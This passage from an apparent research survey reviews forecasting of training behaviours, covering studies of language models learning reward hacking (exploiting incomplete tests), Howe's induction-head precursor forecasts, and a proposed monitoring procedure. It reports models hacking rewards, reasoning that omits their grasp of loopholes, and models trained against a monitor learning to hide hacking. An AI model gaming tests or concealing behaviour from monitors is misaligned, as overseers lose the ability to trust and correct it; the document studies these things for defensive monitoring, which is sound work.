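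Other models of similar size behaved differently. In *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for hacks. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When told to look, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used about 25% and Qwen, the larger model, used under 5%, despite their similar ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also avoids inferring a general effect of scale from hack rates across different models.

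### Forecasting each run from a known circuit

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, July 2026) tests its forecasts more rigorously, but for a much simpler behaviour called induction, in which a model copies from earlier text. For example, after reading "Anna Kovacs" once, the model predicts "Kovacs" the next time "Anna" appears. Induction usually requires the same pair of attention heads that Baherwani and colleagues found for completing number sequences. The head that attends to the previous token tends to form first, so Howe used it as the precursor.

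Howe trained 30 small transformers on an invented language, changing only the random seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training up to that point. It predicted the order in which the runs would start copying almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. A signal that merely detects the change as it happens can therefore also have a high rank correlation.

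Howe's forecasts were modestly better than a simple guess. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) predicts the timing from settings such as batch size and context length, so it would give the same step for all 30 runs. Guessing step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's forecasts were intervals about 300 steps wide, and they contained the true step in all 15 runs held out for testing.

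The study's most useful runs are those in which copying could not appear. Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, which gave them nothing to copy, and five single-layer models, which cannot support the copying circuit. There were no false alarms from the precursor in either group. Howe then invented a second language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without copying. In ten runs where copying was still impossible, the precursor formed every time, producing ten false alarms. Also requiring an early sign of copying at the same evaluation eliminated all ten false alarms, and in runs where copying did appear, this combined rule still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

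Over the whole study, the appropriate version of the rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. If 5 in every 100 training runs would develop some behaviour, a monitor with that false-alarm rate that caught all five would also raise about eight false alarms among the other 95.

A fixed warning time did not survive changes to the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap between precursor and copying 2.3 times as long, and so did halving the batch size. Howe found that a ratio worked better:

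$$t_{\text{copying}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{precursor}}$$

Copying should appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor appears. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, for example, copying should follow at about step 5,950. Howe noticed this ratio only after looking at 80 runs, then fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 and tested it at a new learning rate. The ratios in all five test runs fell within that range.

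These results cover one ability in two-layer networks, which Howe trained on a single graphics card. Howe is the only author and recorded the predictions in his own public repository, not with a third party. He also reports many failures. In earlier experiments on delayed generalisation, a monitor tuned to avoid false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning on familiar runs, but its warning time collapsed when the training method changed.

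### The nearest thing to a replication

Nobody seems to have repeated Howe's run-by-run forecasts. The closest work is another single-author paper, Dong's *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which used the same precursor and ability in public models. Dong fitted a ratio to five Pythia models and used it unchanged to predict the timing in six others. All six predictions were within 25%, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was 1.24, compared with Howe's 1.19. OLMo-1B, a model from a different family, also had a ratio of 1.24.

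This is encouraging, but it is less independent evidence than it looks, because five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed. Howe found that the five Pythia models he examined all acquired copying at the same point in training, as far as the public snapshots can show, so predicting that point for every Pythia model might have worked nearly as well. The close agreement may also be partly luck, because the two authors used different thresholds for when a head has formed, and the ratio depends on the threshold.

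Dong presents the result as a counterexample to the finding by Baherwani and colleagues that such abilities arise at random times. But the two findings are compatible, because the timing may be unpredictable at the start of a run and become predictable once the first head has formed.

### Known behaviours and known precursors

The two main studies have complementary strengths:

| | Beigi and colleagues | Howe |
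|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Exploiting incomplete tests | Copying from earlier text |
| Precursor | Answers to questions about tests | Attention to the previous token |
| Typical warning | 40 of 164 steps (24%) | 975 steps (about 15%) |
| Alarm level fixed in advance | No | Yes |
| Main models | 14 billion parameters | Two layers |

Beigi and colleagues studied a behaviour that matters but did not test an alarm on new runs, whereas Howe ran such a test for a behaviour that is not a concern. Both knew beforehand what to look for. Howe relied on years of research into how copying works, and acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Beigi and colleagues' combined score depends on a collection of hacks that exploit loopholes they already knew about.

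Two other methods don't need such a precursor, but they too need a known exploit. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate hack rates too low to observe. The researchers start the model's reasoning with words that tend to lead to a hack, count how often it then hacks, and correct for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. If the model would write a certain opening one time in a million and then hack 4% of the time, that opening contributes 4 hacks in 100 million attempts.

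Early in training, these estimates were up to 100,000 times too low. Most early hacks came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code, so openings about cheating missed them. Any precursor based on a model's understanding of the hack has this problem, since a model may begin to hack by accident and only later learn to explain what it is doing. The trend in the estimates still separated exploits that later became common from those that did not. But this test was easy, because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The training was also by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

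*SimHack* forecasts hacking before the main run begins, using a simple simulation that tracks how likely the model is to answer each training problem correctly, hack it or fail, and how success on one problem changes behaviour on the others. The researchers fitted the simulation to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when hacking would reach half of all outputs for a 4-billion-parameter model in eight new training set-ups. The median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. This is direct evidence that a forecast can carry over from a smaller model to a larger one, at least when both are trained on the same problems with the same loophole. The starting hack rate alone was a poor predictor, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the 50% level.

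### A monitoring procedure

Together these studies suggest a procedure that a developer could follow. Each step can fail.

1. Name the behaviour and define its onset before training. A hack rate of 25% and one of 50% give different dates for the same run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by trying 12 pairs of thresholds and taking the date that most of them agree on. A behaviour that nobody has listed will get past this step and all the others.

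2. Look for a precursor in small, cheap runs. Check that removing it reduces the behaviour, and that it forecasts better than training loss or the step number. A precursor found in small models may be absent in large ones, which may reach the same behaviour by another route.

3. Create runs in which the behaviour cannot appear, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason. For reward hacking, one such trap would be a model trained to review other people's tests. It would learn to answer all three of the questions above without having any reason to cheat. A developer who skips this step will not know how often the alarm is false.

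4. Set the alarm using several seeds, freeze it, and test it on new runs. Repeat this after any change to the reward or the training settings. A large model usually gets only one full training run, so the calibration has to come from smaller ones, and nobody has shown that a warning time measured on small models holds at the largest scales.

5. During the main run, measure the precursor often. With 40 steps of warning, a check every 50 steps could miss the whole period. Ask the model direct questions as well as reading its reasoning, because about a third of the understanding of loopholes that Beigi and colleagues found this way was missing from the written reasoning. Count the behaviour too, in case it begins by accident. It takes about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens 1% of the time.

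6. If the alarm goes off, pause training, read the outputs and repair the reward. Keep monitoring afterwards, since hacking can return within a few steps or move to another loophole. The alarm may stay on after a successful repair, because the understanding remains. Adding the alarm to the reward is risky, since *SimHack* notes that models trained against a monitor may learn to hide their hacking.

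For long-term planning, the procedure cannot get past the second step. The five attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B might serve as a precursor for planning a couplet, if researchers could watch them form during training. There is no comparable candidate precursor for choosing actions by their expected consequences.
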